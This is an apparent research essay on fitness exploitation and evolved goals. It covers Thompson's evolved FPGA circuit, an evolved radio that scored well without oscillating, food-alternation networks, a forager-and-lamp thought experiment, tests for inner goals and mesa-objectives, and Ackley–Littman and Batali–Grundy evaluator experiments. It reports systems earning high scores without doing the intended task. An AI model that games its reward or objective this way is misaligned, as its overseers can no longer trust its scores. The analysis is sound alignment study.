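Thompson also tested whether the circuit depended on its particular patch of silicon. When he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he then moved this population back to the original region, its best member again lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

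Two chips of the same model can differ considerably. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived Thompson's method on a modern chip because the manufacturer had discontinued his. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator into four chips under the same indoor conditions, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Such differences between chips affect any circuit that uses the speed of its components as its clock.

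### Corrections to the popular version

Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is lively and broadly accurate, but it makes the circuit seem more mysterious and fragile than the paper does.

| Popular account | Thompson's paper |
| --- | --- |
| The circuit used 37 of its 100 logic gates | It used 32 cells |
| Disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart | Clamping the top left cells caused stray pulses or a short delay, and clamping one at the bottom right caused severe damage |
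| It did not work reliably on other chips of the same type | In another region of the same chip it lost about 7% of its score, and 100 generations restored perfect performance |
| It identified the tones more than 50% of the time by generation 1,400 | There was no success rate, and the output at that point was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other |

The claim about other chips is partly true, because the circuit does perform worse on a second chip of the same type. But "did not work reliably" suggests a severe loss of performance, which Thompson's figures for moving the circuit within one chip do not show. Lehman and colleagues also exaggerate when they write that the circuit had evolved to work only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. It needed those conditions to work perfectly, but at 12°C above the normal temperature it still gave the right output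 most of the time.

### Was the fitness function at fault?

The circuit can be classed with Sims's towers, as the product of a flawed fitness function. An engineer would want it to work on any chip of the same type, in summer and in winter, but the score didn't measure this. Thompson called excessive tailoring to the exact conditions of the run the outstanding problem with his approach. He proposed loading each candidate into about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and supplied with a range of voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. This would be a new fitness function if the term includes everything that affects the score, as it did for Sims's creatures.

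Let V(x, c) be how well candidate x does the task under conditions c, and let c₀ be the test conditions. For Thompson's final circuit, F(x) and V(x, c₀) were both high. Let W(x) be the average of V(x, c) over the chips and temperatures a user might encounter. If Thompson wanted a high W, then F was an imperfect measure of what he wanted, because it sampled only a narrow range of conditions.

But one can say this about any design. An ordinary digital chip fails in a furnace, and one can always add "works in a furnace" to the list of things its designer wanted. Fitness exploitation would then cover every failure of every evolved design, and would no longer distinguish Feldt's overflowing brake, which never worked, from a circuit that worked in the laboratory where it evolved. The definition avoids this by comparing F with V(x, c₀), which classifies the towers as exploits but not the circuit.

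Thompson's purpose also counts against calling the circuit an exploit. He wanted to see what evolution would do with the physical behaviour of real silicon without the usual rules of digital design, and he described the tone task as a first step rather than an application. He wrote of the circuit's performance across the temperatures it had evolved in that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". Lehman and colleagues put the circuit under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", not among the misspecified fitness functions.

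Thompson's proposed repair could use the same formula, the difference in average voltage, but measure it on ten chips instead of one. This would change the range of trials, as training on longer episodes did for the shield-collecting agent, which performed better afterward.

Thompson's circuit differs from GenProg's repair of the nullhttpd server, the borderline exploit, which also passed every test and failed outside them. From the start, the repair was meant to keep the server's functions, but Thompson's task did not include working on a second chip.

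So "capability failure" is the better label. One would expect an agent whose inner goal differed from what its score rewarded to do something else competently, and the circuit did not do that in any of these trials. The measured failure was mild, with a small loss of score in one trial and some flickering in two others, but its seriousness depends on the use. Thompson imagined a similar circuit decoding binary data from a telephone line, where a stray pulse could cause a wrong bit. The same pulse in a warning light might go unnoticed.

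### Networks that ignored the food

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune investigated why neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. They evolved networks to control simulated organisms that encountered food items one at a time and decided whether to eat them. Eight inputs identified the item, and two more signalled a reward after nutritious food and a punishment after poison. They randomly reassigned which items were poisonous for each lifetime, so evolution couldn't build the answers into a network and each organism had to learn them by tasting.

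According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers were surprised at one stage of this work to find high-scoring networks with hardly any connections. These networks ignored most of their inputs, yet seemed to distinguish poison from food without the information needed to do so. They succeeded because food and poison always alternated, so they could reverse their most recent result, eating one item and skipping the next. A rule such as "eat unless the last item brought a reward" requires almost no circuitry and, under these conditions, makes at most one mistake, at the start.

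The researchers solved the problem in the published experiment by showing each organism the season's four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, in a random order every day. A slight pattern remains, because after a nutritious item, two of the other three that day are poisonous. But a network that learns the individual items will do better than one that relies on this pattern.

Like Thompson's circuit, these networks relied on something that never changed during the run. They ate food and avoided poison, but the researchers wanted to study learning, and the networks earned their high scores without learning anything about any food item. An observer could discover this without changing the schedule, by checking which inputs the networks used. V(x, c₀) was therefore low, so this was fitness exploitation and not only a failure to generalize to other schedules. Thompson's circuit also used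 unexpected means, but Thompson had deliberately left the means open and asked only for the right output.

Thompson had also shuffled his ten bursts for every test, a precaution that the food experiment initially lacked. If the two tones had alternated, a circuit could in principle have scored well by switching its output every half second, regardless of their frequency.

### The evolved radio and the soldering iron

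Bird and Layzell report both kinds of failure from the same equipment. Layzell had built a circuit board that let a computer connect transistors through a grid of electronic switches. He used it to evolve oscillators, which are circuits that generate a regular signal without an input signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz.

Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

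fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and k is a scaling constant. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest is largest when the signal is steady, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The score was just a at 60 Hz or below, because the equipment might have been detecting 50 Hz mains hum.

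Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. Copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the radio signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

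The radio was a case of fitness exploitation. The run was supposed to produce oscillators, but the radio didn't oscillate properly even with the PCs running and every other test condition in place. It scored highly because the fitness function rewarded any amplification and the sampling was too short to reveal how unsteady the signal was. Bird and Layzell still value the result because they are interested in how new senses evolve. They know of only one earlier device that developed its own sensors in a similar way, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

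An oscillator evolved by Whitley and colleagues is a less clear case of an exploit. Its score depended only on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target. The winning circuit reached the target, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts were off by as much as 100 Hz. The researchers accept that it completed the task. Someone who wanted a regular beat would call it an exploit, and adding a term like Layzell's f_min / f_max to the score might have prevented the irregular intervals.

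Some of Layzell's real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, with the soldering iron on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors of an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because they were using it as a path to 0 volts.

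All of these circuits worked during the test, so they are capability failures. The circuits that stopped working are better examples than Thompson's because they lost their function completely. Bird and Layzell compare them to organisms in stable environments, which can specialize narrowly, whereas more general solutions evolve where conditions vary. Thompson applied the same logic in a later apparatus, the Evolvatron. Whitley and colleagues explain that it exposed circuits to a range of controlled conditions during evolution to make them more robust. When Thompson first proposed such a test, he warned that it could not include every combination of conditions. He listed temperature, supply voltage and differences between chips, but other influences, such as a soldering iron on the next workbench, would have been hard to anticipate.

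## What counts as an evolved goal, and how to test for one

When a creature moves about and chooses between directions, we can ask what it is pursuing, and the answer depends on how strictly we define "goal". This question never came up with Thompson's circuit, because when it failed, it did nothing else competently.

### Directed behaviour, robust pursuit and an internal standard

Under the weakest definition, a system has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is trying to reach some result. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version of this. A mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is doing its best to get cheese" predicts its turns, and a mouse that turns at random scores lowest. By this definition, a thermostat and a sunflower also have goals.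 Older lists of outward signs include a tendency to take the easiest route to a goal. *Cognitive Ethology*, a review of research on animal minds, mentions this sign and repeats the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that nobody can recognize the easiest route without already knowing the goal.

Under a stricter definition, an agent has a goal only if it competently pursues the same thing when conditions change. The definition must always specify the range of changes. For example, a small cart with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, turns towards a lamp wherever the lamp stands, so it passes if only the lamp's position changes. If a wall stands between the cart and the lamp, the cart pushes against the wall, whereas an agent that plans goes round it.

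The strictest definition requires an identifiable evaluator or search process inside the agent that selects its actions or guides its learning. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe goal-seeking in roughly this way, as feedback that regulates behaviour to bring about an internally represented state of the world. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, use the term "motivation system" for the mechanism by which an animal evaluates how its actions affect its fitness. They argue that at least one such mechanism must be innate, because learning requires a way to tell good results from bad. If the animal had to learn that too, it would need another evaluator to learn it, and so on without end.

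| | Looks directed | Robust pursuit | Internal standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes for changes in the weather, no if the boiler fails | Barely: the set temperature |
| Light-turning reflex | Yes | Yes if the lamp moves, no if a wall blocks the way | No |
| Planning agent | Yes | Yes, within its abilities | Yes |

The thermostat is hard to classify because its set temperature is a sort of internal standard, but it can only switch the heating on or off. One could exclude it by requiring a wider choice of actions, but it has one feature worth keeping in the definition. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 25 degrees, the same mechanism works towards the new temperature. The cart has no such dial, so sending it somewhere else would require rewiring its response.

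An inner goal needs an internal standard. Robust pursuit of an outcome is good evidence of such a standard but not proof, because a large enough table of prepared responses could behave just as competently. An agent can also have an internal standard without pursuing it robustly, since in new conditions it may keep the standard but lose the skill to act on it.

### The forager and the lamp

A constructed example keeps the possibilities apart. A forager lives on a strip of squares. In every trial of the evolutionary run, the experimenter puts one piece of food on a random square and a lamp right beside it, so close that the two count as one place. The forager can smell the food and see the light, and each signal has the strength 1/(1 + d) at a distance of d squares. An inherited evaluation network rates the neighbouring squares:

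rating = w × smell + (1 − w) × light

Here w is an inherited number between 0 and 1. The forager keeps stepping to the better neighbouring square until no neighbour is better than the square it is on. Another inherited trait determines whether it then bites at whatever is in front of it. The experimenter wants the forager to find food and eat it.

While the food and lamp are together, smell and light are equally strong on every square, so the rating is 1/(1 + d) for any w. A forager with w = 0.9, which relies mostly on smell, takes the same steps as one with w = 0.1, which relies mostly on light.

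Now the experimenter puts the food on square 0, the lamp on square 10 and the forager on square 5. With w = 0.9, the next square on the food side rates 0.194 and the one on the lamp side 0.149, so the forager heads for the food. With w = 0.1, the two ratings are swapped and it heads for the lamp. A different forager might move purposefully only when smell and light grow stronger together, and otherwise at random. That rule worked perfectly during evolution, but between the food and the lamp every step strengthens one signal and weakens the other, so the forager wanders.

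Whether the forager's walk to the lamp is an inner-goal failure depends on what the experimenter scored. If the score was food eaten, the forager earns nothing at the lamp, because it tries to eat but there is no food. This is an inner-goal failure, since the fitness function rewarded the right thing but the forager's own rating led it to the lamp.

Suppose instead that the experimenter scored time spent near the lamp, perhaps because that was easier to record than eating. Biting then adds nothing to the score, and a forager that rests beside the lamp without eating gets full marks. Its rating matches the fitness function, which doesn't match the task. This is fitness exploitation, and it is visible in the original trials. Some foragers in this run may bite anyway. They don't yet meet the definition, because they feed themselves in the original trials, but moving the food away from the lamp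 reveals the same flaw in the score, since they still get full marks for staying at the lamp.

| In the separated trial, the forager | If the score was food eaten | If the score was time near the lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| goes to the food | High score, task done | Low score, task done: the inner goal departs from the score and happens to suit the experimenter |
| goes to the lamp | Low score, no food eaten: inner-goal failure | High score, no food eaten: the score is at fault |
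| wanders | Low score: capability failure | Low score: capability failure |

### Why the original trials cannot separate the goals

Foragers with a high w and foragers with a low w behave alike in the original trials, as the door-seeker and the red-seeker did in mazes where every door was red. Selection therefore doesn't favor either, and the value of w depends on the starting population, the mutations and luck. An observer also can't infer w from the foragers' behavior in these trials, even after watching a million more of the same kind.

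If light carried further than smell, the lamp-seekers, which are the foragers with a low w, would find the food sooner from a distance. A score based only on food eaten would then favour them instead of producing a tie.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) similarly argue that an animal's behaviour will look rational in its normal surroundings even if no reasoning lies behind it, because evolution has fitted the behaviour to those surroundings. They conclude that one can tell whether the animal is reasoning only where its actions don't have their usual consequences.

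### Organisms that execute adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists reached a similar conclusion in a dispute about people. Tooby and Cosmides object to treating whatever an organism does now as an attempt to maximize its current fitness. They argue that this habit confuses two levels. Selection is a feedback process that superficially resembles goal-seeking, and some organisms contain mechanisms that really do seek goals, so people mistakenly attribute evolution's "goal" to the organism. But selection built those mechanisms under past conditions, present conditions played no part, and the mechanisms keep working in their own way whether or not the result still helps. Symons (1990) likewise argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past.

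One example is sexual disinterest between people who grew up together. Inbreeding is harmful, but people can't perceive relatedness directly. For most of human history, children who spent their first years in close contact were usually relatives, so a mechanism that used early contact as its cue reduced inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children in small groups from infancy, so early contact no longer indicated kinship, much as the lamp no longer indicates food once the two are separated. Those children later showed little sexual interest in one another, although avoiding a healthy, unrelated and available partner does nothing in particular for fitness.

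Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its slogan from Tooby and Cosmides. It notes that a person who set out to maximize the spread of his genes would never eat a cookie unless he was starving. It also compares organisms to a screwdriver, which has a cause (a designer's plan), a shape, consequences and a meaning to its users. Only the shape is in the screwdriver. The same distinctions apply to the forager. The experimenter's phrase "food-finder" does not describe the cause of the forager's rating (a line of ancestors that ate beside lamps), the rating's shape (a particular w) or its consequence in a separated trial (possibly starvation).

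The slogan is consistent with organisms having goals. Tooby and Cosmides say outright that some psychological structures contain goal-seeking subsystems. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry that makes the eater want more of the same kind of food, which is an evaluator by the strictest definition. The claim is that these systems don't evaluate fitness. We should expect the same of the forager, because the experimenter computes its score after the trial and the forager senses only smell and light. Any standard it inherits has to use those.

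Some biologists reject explanations based on past advantages as methodologically weak, partly because nobody can observe the past. Tooby and Cosmides reply that this difficulty doesn't justify using the wrong conditions instead. The difficulty mostly disappears in artificial evolution, because an experimenter who kept the settings can look up the conditions every generation faced.

### Three tests

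The easiest test is to check whether the forager does the intended task in the original conditions. The experimenter watches it and counts the food it eats instead of reading its score. If the score is high and the food is untouched, the forager has exploited the fitness function. If the food is gone, the rule was good enough for those trials, but the experimenter can't infer anything about w from that result.

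The next test changes the conditions but keeps the fitness function, because if both changed, a lower score might reflect only the new function. The separated trial is one such test, and the table above gives its possible results. A single walk to the lamp proves little. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that a single episode is uninterpretable and that interpreting behaviour requires whole classes of sensory input. The experimenter should therefore swap the two ends, vary the distances and put a barrier in the way. The experimenter should also present food without a lamp, because a forager that has lost its sense of smell will go to the lamp whatever its rating favours.

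Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon in an experiment of nearly the same design. The bird pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and this renewed pairing restarted the pecking. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked in order to get food, it should have learned to stop, because food now came only when it didn't peck.

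A negative result can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson mention rats that had learned to do something that gave them sucrose solution. One would expect a change from hunger to thirst to alter how much the rats wanted the solution, and so how they acted, but it did so only in rats that had earlier had a chance to consume sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who had not given the rats that chance would have wrongly concluded that a desire for the solution played no part in their behavior.

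The same kind of test works on systems that nobody evolved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through small mazes towards a goal square. In some mazes it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the door was removed but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key, though it reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Rotating or reflecting ordinary mazes made no significant difference, so a general preference for certain layouts is an unlikely explanation. The model has some tendency to approach keys, but these results don't show whether anything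 inside it rates keys as worth having.

The forager's walk to the lamp leaves the same doubt. The two-sensor cart would also go to the lamp in every version of the separated trial except the one with the barrier, and a slightly better reflex might get past that. So the last test is to inspect or replace the internal evaluator. The experimenter can record the rating while moving the food and the lamp independently, to see which one it follows. The experimenter can also do the equivalent of turning the thermostat's dial, by replacing a forager's evaluation network, which has w = 0.1, with one that has w = 0.9 and changing nothing else. If the rating selects the steps, the forager should now go to the food as skilfully as it went to the lamp.

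If the swap changes nothing, the forager probably doesn't use that network, or some other part duplicates its work. If the forager starts to stumble about, the swap has damaged it, and the experimenter has learned little about its goal. Replacing almost any working part will change behaviour somehow, so the experimenter should predict the direction of the change beforehand. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot control models, shows how easily such a change could be misread. It replaced a model's internal representation of the near future with one that belonged to a different target. The commands to the robot's joints changed by an average of 0.030 radians, but the commanded movement shifted towards the new target by only 0.56 mm on average, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.299 mm. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment showed that the actions changed but did not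 establish a change of goal.

Other interventions have given clearer results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the internal signals that seemed to encode a trained agent's plan in a box-pushing puzzle. Overwriting them made the agent form and carry out worse plans. This is good evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan, although a plan is a route, not a standard for choosing where to go. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent more like the forager. It headed for whichever nearby region most resembled the goal in its own internal representation, even when a shorter path led straight to the real goal. When the researchers made one room's representation the exact opposite of the goal's, the agent found routes around that room. The paper describes these experiments as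 preliminary, but the agent's behavior changed as one would expect if it used similarity to the goal as its standard.

### Is a goal only an observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no test of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description. A mouse may also reliably find cheese while aware only of looking for "something yellow", in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. They think that examining a system's internal mechanism doesn't identify its goal either, because very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that another program did no better than chance at identifying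 each network's task from its raw weights. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats describing a system as having beliefs and goals as one level of explanation among several. On their reading, several such descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the observer's model of it.

Much of this is right. The forager with w = 0.9 is an example, because its rating follows smell. If one square had the scent of food and another had odourless food, it would go to the scent, and "it seeks food" would be too generous a description. A trial can only distinguish between descriptions that predict different behaviour in it. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal completely. They say this requires the agent to behave optimally and generalize perfectly,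 the situation to be fully observable, and the experimenter to be free to design any environment, but no real forager meets these conditions.

Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that the choice of description isn't free, because a goal belongs in an explanation only if it brings together cases that no single mechanism covers. When one mechanism turns out to account for all of them, people say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and drop the goal. Evidence can therefore defeat the claim that something has a goal, which makes the claim more than a manner of speaking. The standard is demanding, and the forager on its strip might not meet it, since one simple rule produces its every step.

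For evolved agents, the separated trial and the swap provide a better reply. "It seeks the lamp" has a definite meaning only when an alternative is given, as in "the lamp and not the food". Two observers with different vocabularies will then both find the forager on square 10. If someone changes w and the forager walks to square 0 instead, the cause is a number in its genotype, which was there before anybody described it. The experiment with 1,000 networks doesn't count against this. It showed that one program could not identify the task from the weights of many separately trained networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the program's limitations may explain the failure. A swap compares one agent with itself before and after a single change, so it doesn't matter how other agents implement the same goal.

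The reply is strongest when the experimenter built the agent with a separate evaluation network and so knows which part to test. If evolution has produced a single network whose functions are intermixed, there may be no separate part to remove and replace. There may then be no clear answer to whether the agent has a goal in the strict sense, and the evidence would support only the claim that "it reliably goes to the lamp."

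## Experiments in which agents evolved their own motivation

In the early 1990s a few researchers built agents with a separate, inherited network that rated the agent's situation. The best-known experiment is in Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Its agents were born with a standard of good and bad, and they learned during their lives how to satisfy it.

### Two networks in each agent

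The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. Each agent senses nearby objects and its own condition, and at every step it moves to one of the four neighbouring squares. An agent with enough energy can reproduce, either by copying its genome with occasional mutations or by combining it with a nearby agent's. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that no fitness function scores these agents. The world is open-ended, and fitness is just success at leaving offspring.

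The genome sets the connection weights of two neural networks. The evaluation network produces a single number for how good the agent's current state is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and its weights change from their inherited values through learning. At each step the agent compares its latest evaluation with the previous one. If the number has risen, learning makes the last move more likely in that situation, and if it has fallen, less likely.

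Suppose an agent's evaluation network puts a large positive weight on nearby plants. The agent steps north, a plant comes closer, and the evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This rise makes the agent more likely to step north the next time it has that view. If the network had put the same weight on nearby carnivores, the agent would have learned to approach carnivores in the same way.

The evaluation network is therefore an internal standard in the strictest sense, and it resembles what AI researchers later called a mesa-objective, the objective of a learned system that is itself an optimizer. It guides behavior less directly than the lamp-and-food forager's rating does. The forager checks its rating before every step, whereas these agents act on habits trained by their evaluations. Batali and Grundy add that this standard was fairly easy to evolve, because the network's inputs included the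 agent's health and energy, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced.

### How much the evolved standards helped

Mitchell and Forrest report a comparison of populations that could both learn and evolve, only learn, or only evolve. Performance was measured roughly as the average time until a population died out, over many runs. Populations that could do both lasted longest, those that could only learn lasted nearly as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

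Selection could not have shaped the evaluation networks of agents that learned but did not evolve, yet their populations lasted nearly as long as those with both learning and evolution. Evolved standards can therefore explain only the small average difference between the two groups.

The original experiment was published without code, learning rates or any measure of the variation between runs, so it was hard to conclude more from it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and published all its settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent and stopped every trial after 2,000 steps.

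| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
| --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three original groups rank in the same order, and the top two differ by about 6%. The agents that could only evolve did worse than agents that moved at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps is too little time for selection to work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo gained far more by replacing both networks with short lists of weighted rules, which raised the average for learning and evolution to 1,277 steps. About 12% of the populations that had neural networks and could both learn and evolve were still alive when their trials ended, so the new figures are poor evidence about very long-lived populations. Ackley and Littman based their most interesting claims on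 a detailed history of one such population.

### From learned to innate behaviour

Ackley and Littman attribute that population's long life partly to the Baldwin effect. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning can guide evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, and the offspring born closer to performing it spend less time learning it. Over many generations the behaviour can become innate.

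Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated the effect in 1987 with a much simpler model, which Mitchell and Forrest describe. Each network had 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible settings worked. A gene could fix a connection or leave it open, and each network had 1,000 random guesses at its open connections. A network with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has 1,024 settings to search, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Networks with more connections fixed correctly found the answer sooner and left more offspring, until some were born with every connection right. Without learning, the search never found the answer. As Batali and Grundy observe, however, the experimenters told each network when it had succeeded. Ackley and Littman's agents had to judge their own results.

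The evidence for the Baldwin effect in their world comes from the genes for approaching food. Early in the run, the genes that rated closeness to food hardly varied across the population, while the starting weights of the action network varied a lot. Later the pattern reversed. When a gene hardly varies, selection is probably preserving it. Early agents had to learn to approach food, so a mutation that damaged their preference for being near food was harmful. Later agents approached food from birth and needed that preference less. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

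An agent can therefore carry an evaluation network that no longer has much effect on its behaviour. An early agent that walked to a plant had learned to do so because its evaluation network rated this as good, whereas a late one may have walked there by reflex. An observer could not tell them apart by watching that one walk. Replacing the evaluation network at birth would distinguish them, since it should change what the early agent learns but have little immediate effect on the late one.

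### Shielding

According to Ackley and Littman, what they call shielding contributed to the same population's eventual extinction. The name suggests that good inherited behaviour can protect a bad evaluation network from selection. Suppose a mutation makes an agent's evaluation network rate carnivores as good. An agent that has to learn how to treat carnivores will soon die, but one born with a strong habit of fleeing may seldom get close enough for the bad rating to matter, and it will pass on both the habit and the mutation. Such mutations could build up in the population while its behaviour still looked sound.

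The protection could not be complete, because the agent keeps learning. Each time it flees and its evaluation drops as a result, learning slightly weakens the habit of fleeing. The bad standard stays harmless only if the agent meets carnivores too rarely, or learns too slowly, to lose the habit before it reproduces. Such a population would be vulnerable to any change that made encounters more frequent.

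The food genes support part of this account, since they suggest that selection on a rating weakens once the behaviour is innate. But more variation in a rating does not show that the typical rating had become wrong, or what killed the population. Mitchell and Forrest list shielding and the Baldwin effect as the two main results, but they describe only the Baldwin effect. Another experiment provides better evidence that inherited behaviour can protect a poor evaluator.

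### Sixteen states and four actions

Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a standard could evolve without helpful inputs such as health and energy. Each of their worlds has 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. One rule determines where each action leads, and another gives every state a score of +1, 0 or −1. An agent sees only the number of its current state, in binary, and its fitness is the average score of the states its actions lead to. Each run had 60 agents, and the published averages cover ten runs for each combination of world and agent design.

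The design closest to Ackley and Littman's has an action network and an inherited evaluation network. After each action, the evaluation network rates the new state between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 makes the agent more likely to repeat that action in the same state, while a lower rating makes it less likely to, at a tenth of the learning rate. The agents never receive their scores, so learning can help them only if evolution has made the ratings roughly agree with the scores.

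The table shows the results after 200 generations for agents that could learn and, for comparison, agents that could not. The learners went through all 16 states 100 times.

| World | What a state's score depends on | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Correlation between rating and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count-flip | The number of ones in its binary form | 0.685 | 0.598 | About 0.25 |
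| Mod-inc | Its remainder after division by 3 | 0.447 | 0.461 | About 0.4 |
| Small-world | Its remainder after division by 4 | 0.441 | 0.576 | Just over 0.7 |

The fitness figures can only be compared within a row. They also appear to be rescaled, since no agent in count-flip can average more than 0.5 on the raw scores.

With this design, learning gave a clear benefit only in small-world. Batali and Grundy explain that learning splits the problem into two parts, with evolution determining which states are good and the agent then learning how to reach them. In small-world both parts are fairly easy, while the best action in each state is harder to evolve directly. In the other two worlds, the two parts are also hard. Learners are also at a disadvantage because the mistakes they make while learning count towards their fitness.

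The small-world evaluators' correlation of 0.7 is fairly close to the highest one could expect, because training uses only whether a rating is above or below 0.5. In small-world, a network that rated the four +1 states at 1 and everything else at 0 would have a correlation of 4/√24, or about 0.82. Giving the neutral states a rating in between would raise the correlation but wouldn't help an agent in training. The same calculation gives almost 0.9 in the other two worlds, so a correlation of 0.25 or 0.4 there means that the inherited standard was a poor guide to fitness.

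A different design gives better evidence about shielding. These agents learned to predict how their evaluation network would rate the result of each action, and chose the action with the best prediction. In count-flip and mod-inc, after the same amount of learning, the correlation barely rose above zero. Batali and Grundy then started each agent's prediction network with random weights instead of inherited ones, so that it could improve only by learning. The agents' fitness fell sharply, but their evaluation networks became more accurate. So poor evaluators had survived selection as long as agents could inherit useful behaviour. This did not hold for the agents with an action network, in which the correlation reached about the same level either way.

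### Errors that may have been useful

Batali and Grundy conclude that the errors in the evolved ratings were often an advantage. A reader can check this by hand using their detailed results for one agent. The agent evolved in small-world, where every action moves it forward one, two or three states, and state 0 follows state 15. States numbered in multiples of 4 score +1, the states just after them score −1, and the rest score 0.

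After 200 generations, this agent's evaluation network rated all four +1 states as good and all four −1 states as bad. It also rated states 2, 10 and 14 as good, although they score 0. This could help the agent avoid −1 states. From state 12, for example, the agent can move to 13, 14 or 15, which score −1, 0 and 0. If the network rated only +1 states as good, it would rate all three moves as bad, and training would not steer the agent away from 13 in particular. Because the network rates 14 as good, training teaches the agent to jump over 13. The good ratings for 2 and 10 help in the same way when the agent is on 0 or 8.

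The errors also lose the agent points. From state 7 it can reach 8, which scores +1, but its evaluator rates 10 just as highly, and the agent learned to go there. From 11 it learned to go to 14 instead of 12. Taking its most likely action in each state, the agent collected 1 point over the 16 states at birth and 10 after learning. The maximum is 12, and it lost the other two points at 7 and 11. Without the errors, it would have lost 1.25 points on average if it had acted at random in states 0, 8 and 12, so by this rough count the errors lost it slightly more than they saved.

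One agent is not enough evidence to decide the question, and the count does not measure any effect on the speed of learning. But Batali and Grundy did not run the obvious comparison, in which some agents receive an accurate evaluator. They also suggest that the errors help by concentrating an agent's experience on fewer states, but this seems less convincing because every agent encountered all 16 states in each round of learning.

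The errors may come from an easy cue. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1. All the +1 states in small-world are even and all the −1 states are odd, so a network can distinguish the best from the worst by the last digit alone. The agent's evaluator nearly follows that rule, approving of every even state except 6. A published agent of the predicting design approves of the same seven states. If this explanation is right, evenness had the same role here as the colour of the doors in the maze example.

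A third design shows that one cannot always read an agent's goal from its evaluation network alone. These agents also had a network that predicted the next state, and they chose the action whose predicted result their evaluation network rated highest. Training corrected the predictions using the actual next state, but the average prediction error still rose slightly over the generations while fitness improved. One agent nearly always predicted a state between 8 and 15, whatever it did. This was mostly harmless because states eight apart have the same score.

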